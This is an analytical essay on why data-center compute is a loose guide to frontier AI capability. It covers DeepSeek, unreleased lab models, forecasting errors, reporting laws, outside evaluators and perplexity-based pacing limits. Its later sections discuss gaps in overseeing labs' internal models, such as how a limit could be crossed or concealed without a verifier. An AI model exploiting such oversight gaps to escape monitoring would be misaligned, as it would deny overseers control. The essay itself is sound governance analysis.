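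The efficiency of DeepSeek's methods explains more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 does.

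However, comparing DeepSeek with Llama makes its achievement look larger than it was. Patel and colleagues say the compute needed for a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so they expected somebody to match GPT-4o more cheaply. They credit DeepSeek with doing so first. They also think some of its training data came from OpenAI's models, in which case part of the saving depended on OpenAI's much larger investment.

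Efficiency is the most troubling explanation for people who watch data centers, because they could have measured every site in China correctly and still misjudged the models. But large sites remain useful, because a developer with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a better model. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told Congress he saw some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency showed export controls had failed. He also said it was wrong to conclude that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

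The easiest explanation for the market's reaction is that investors had ignored public evidence. They could have read about the 10,000 A100s in 2023, V2's low prices in May 2024, and V3's cost a month before they sold their Nvidia shares. Liang kept a very low profile, and according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, his only two interviews were with a Chinese outlet. But DeepSeek's technical papers were in English and free to read. Its chatbot app, which came out the week before the crash, seems to have persuaded people who had never looked at the papers.

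If inattention was the main problem, better satellites would not have helped, but a few analysts who read Chinese and followed the research could have given ample warning. However, DeepSeek wanted other researchers to know about its work. A covert project could use equally efficient methods at an equally small site and publish nothing. An agency would then need spies or chip records to find it.

### DeepSeek's position in 2026

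DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to LabIndex, a catalog of AI models. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, its main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. If the chips were as efficient as they were for V3, about 6,000 H800s drawing a little over 8 MW could have finished the run in 57 days. So more than a year after the crash, DeepSeek's largest known training run could still have fit in a site that satellites might miss.

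The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reported that V4-Pro trailed the best American models in some areas. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training for the smaller model, V4-Flash, but didn't say which part. This matters because the initial training takes far more computing than the later stages. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that a team led by Huawei carried out later-stage training of that model in June on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) called this a leap but reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

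According to a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the chips would use 23 MW and could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its later-stage training. He found no proof that V4's initial training used Huawei hardware, and he thinks DeepSeek still saves its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

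That may change soon. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028, because it can't buy the compute it needs elsewhere. In December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its newer V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

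Estimates of how far DeepSeek is behind the frontier vary widely. On LiveBench, a set of test questions, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. A Bloomberg Intelligence report put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 9% in May (quoted in 凤凰网, *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低*, 2026). But according to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek considered itself 12 to 18 months behind. In November, Ahmed warned of a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models in general (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

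These figures don't necessarily conflict. A gap of two or three points on a test can represent many months of work, especially near the top of the scale. Liang was also speaking before V4.1 Flash came out, and the benchmark covers only models that outsiders can test. DeepSeek is still a strong developer somewhat behind the leaders, and it hasn't built AGI.

DeepSeek's future computers should be much easier to see. The 160,000 Ascend chips it reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia would need about 230 MW, based on the power per chip implied by Cunningham's estimate, and satellite analysts are unlikely to overlook a site that large. But DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on those chips, so its next model may be trained elsewhere.

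## Advances made inside known sites before the public hears of them

DeepSeek published its methods, and investors still overlooked them. The leading American companies publish much less about the models they are working on. For a time after a new model starts to do impressive things, only the laboratory's staff and the people they tell know about it. This happened at least three times in 2026, at companies whose largest data centers anyone could look up.

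### Claude Mythos

In early 2026 outsiders could know that Anthropic used Amazon's New Carlisle campus and could estimate the site's compute, but they couldn't know that the company had a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The first public sign of the model, Claude Mythos, came on March 26, when a misconfigured website system exposed internal documents about it, according to Build Fast with AI, a site about AI tools. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed.

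On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The programmer Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) counted more than forty organizations with access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The public could read a 244-page model card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

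The public got a version called Fable 5 on June 9, according to mythos.one, a site that tracks the model. That was nine weeks after the announcement and almost eleven after the leak. The model existed before the leak, so the full delay was longer. The public still has less access than trusted partners, because Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, while the partners can use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

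This secrecy was mild. From April on, the public knew roughly what Mythos could do but had to take the word of Anthropic or its partners for most of it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow that follows them could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

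OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for its proof. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing it in a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

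During this time, outsiders could see OpenAI's data centers and use its public model, GPT-6 Astra, but they couldn't tell that OpenAI had something "significantly more capable". Satellites with free imagery, which pass every three days or so, might have photographed Stargate Abilene once or twice between the start of training and the launch of the agents, and the pictures would have shown the same roofs and chillers.

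After a computer checked the proof on September 6, OpenAI contacted Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, whose work on a related problem had prompted the rumor. On a call with reporters, OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The public therefore learned of the proof after three days and of the model after eleven, but couldn't use the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

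The gap was so short because OpenAI wanted people to know how fast AI was advancing. A company that preferred to use such a model quietly could have waited much longer.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

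Outsiders had a hint of this in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. A careful reader could have guessed that stronger models would go further, but couldn't have known that they already had.

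Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government made the first public announcement on December 2. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but that a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms.

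The companies are also withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the advances stayed secret. The details are still secret, with good reason. Publishing the methods would help attackers, and the two companies won't finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption until the first half of 2027. But two laboratories found such weaknesses independently, so a third might do the same, perhaps in a country that wouldn't announce it.

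### Why compute is a loose guide to capability

Someone who knew the size of every OpenAI data center still couldn't have predicted the Navier–Stokes proof, partly because models keep improving after pretraining, during reinforcement learning on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their later training left them at 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

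A developer can also get more from a finished model by spending more computation on each answer. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. If it uses a trillion of its numbers for each token, at two operations per number, the writing took:

130 × 10^9 tokens × 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is as much compute as 2.6 billion ordinary questions use, but about a two-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Spread over 88 hours, with the chips running at a tenth of their peak rate, it would occupy about 4,100 H100e, or 0.4% of Stargate Abilene. Processing the text that the agents read would add to this, perhaps several times over, but an observer outside the fence would still have no chance of noticing the work. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems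 would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

How the agents work together also matters. Nearly 100 of them solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, in 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Different groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI periodically collected the best ideas and shared them among the groups. Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with 5,000 for Euler. OpenAI could decide to reassign and coordinate its agents this way in an afternoon, without ordering any chips.

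Compute still matters a great deal, since a company with few chips couldn't have trained the model or run so many agents. The amount of compute a company has indicates whether it is likely to make such discoveries, but is a poor guide to when it will make them.

### What forecasters expected

The construction of the large data centers was public knowledge in 2025, but most forecasters still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the table below, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming, and superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

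| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
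| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters, but his forecasts for the two tests were still far off. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, which makes the later gains look sudden. A better map of data center construction sites wouldn't have corrected either mistake.

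Company leaders did better. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. Seeing their own unreleased models probably helped them, although they also had a commercial interest in sounding confident.

One exception to "almost everyone" is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

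### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

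These tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models did much worse when a task required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

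Because METR's November results cover only public models, they lag behind the laboratories. If internal models follow the same trend, the size of the lag depends on how long a company keeps a model to itself. For a gap of nine weeks, like the one between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5, the calculation is:

27 hours × 2^(2.1 months ÷ 3.6 months) ≈ 40 hours

A six-month gap would give about 86 hours, more than three times the public figure. The same delay hides more progress when AI improves faster.

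The horizons are imprecise. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that they would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, when Cotra was working at METR, that guess seemed much too low to her because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from its predecessor's 5. But the margin of error on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The latest figure suggests that the January guess was only a little low, although METR has since changed the tasks.

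Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. He reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

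Outsiders can also overestimate what laboratories have. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from general test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test and harder to check, so a laboratory might have a model that can prove a famous theorem but can't reliably finish a researcher's ordinary week of work.

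### Legal duties to report internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

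Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace. OpenAI published the proof eleven days after it started training its new model, which is about an eighth of that interval. A summary wouldn't have had to mention the proof anyway, because the summaries cover catastrophic risks and a theorem about fluids isn't one.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on models that companies sell. Developers who sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. The AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, also requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. But the Act's definition of general-purpose AI models excludes those used only for research and development before they go on sale, so a laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers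 might not have to report it.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees who work on the most serious safety risks, if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. These protections could expose a reckless internal project, but they would do little to reveal an advance that was surprising without being dangerous. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers in the future as AI agents do more of the work. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did work that might once have needed many mathematicians, any of whom could have told someone about it.

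### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators could test a model before the laboratory's own staff start to rely on it, but the Navier–Stokes case shows that timing the test would be hard. The model had been in training for four days when the agents started, and OpenAI switched them to a better version partway through. A single test at the start would have measured a model that was soon out of date, so evaluators would have to stay on site and keep testing.

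METR researchers with extensive access to Anthropic's internal information concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Most of the speedup was probably due to AI doing AI research, which is the development governments would most want to know about under MAIM.

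But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than trusting Anthropic's but not as good as seeing the evidence themselves.

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, describes the difficulties of an earlier METR study of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators had to justify every question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. They couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail, so they had little chance of finding a problem they hadn't thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR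 could discuss everything the companies had shared. In one exercise, only one METR employee knew the findings, and hid them from their manager for three weeks.

The blog favors the "total research transparency" of Plan A, under which anybody could see nearly all AI research and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Outsiders could then notice an unexpected advance almost as soon as the laboratory did. The blog acknowledges that companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It says the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors.

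Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute among different uses. Outsiders would learn from the compute figures what the data centers are used for, which they can't learn from photographs. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have, and to let them monitor these figures.

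### Pacing by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure of progress, called perplexity. A pretrained model reads text it has never seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss and its perplexity depend on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(average of ln(probability of the correct token))

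perplexity = e^loss

According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used its own unpublished code as the test text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, so small improvements in prediction evidently accompany large improvements in ability.

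Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The public learned of the pause about two months late, so a slowdown can evidently stay as well hidden as an advance.

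Perplexity does have an advantage over compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each operation. A limit on compute misses this progress, while a limit on loss would catch at least the part that improves pretraining.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a friendly reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he released Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, as GPT-4o and o1 show. If laboratories limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own code,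 so Anthropic's numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. By that estimate, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit gave those companies a stronger reason to improve everything else. The limit also wouldn't restrict the number of agents, since 10,000 copies of a model have the same perplexity as one.

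Somebody would also have to check the scores. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, so a company could cross a limit without noticing, or conceal that it had crossed one. Kaplan wants evaluators inside the laboratories. They could run every company's models on the same secret text, which would make the scores comparable and harder to game. But they would need access to models that the companies may not have told anyone about.
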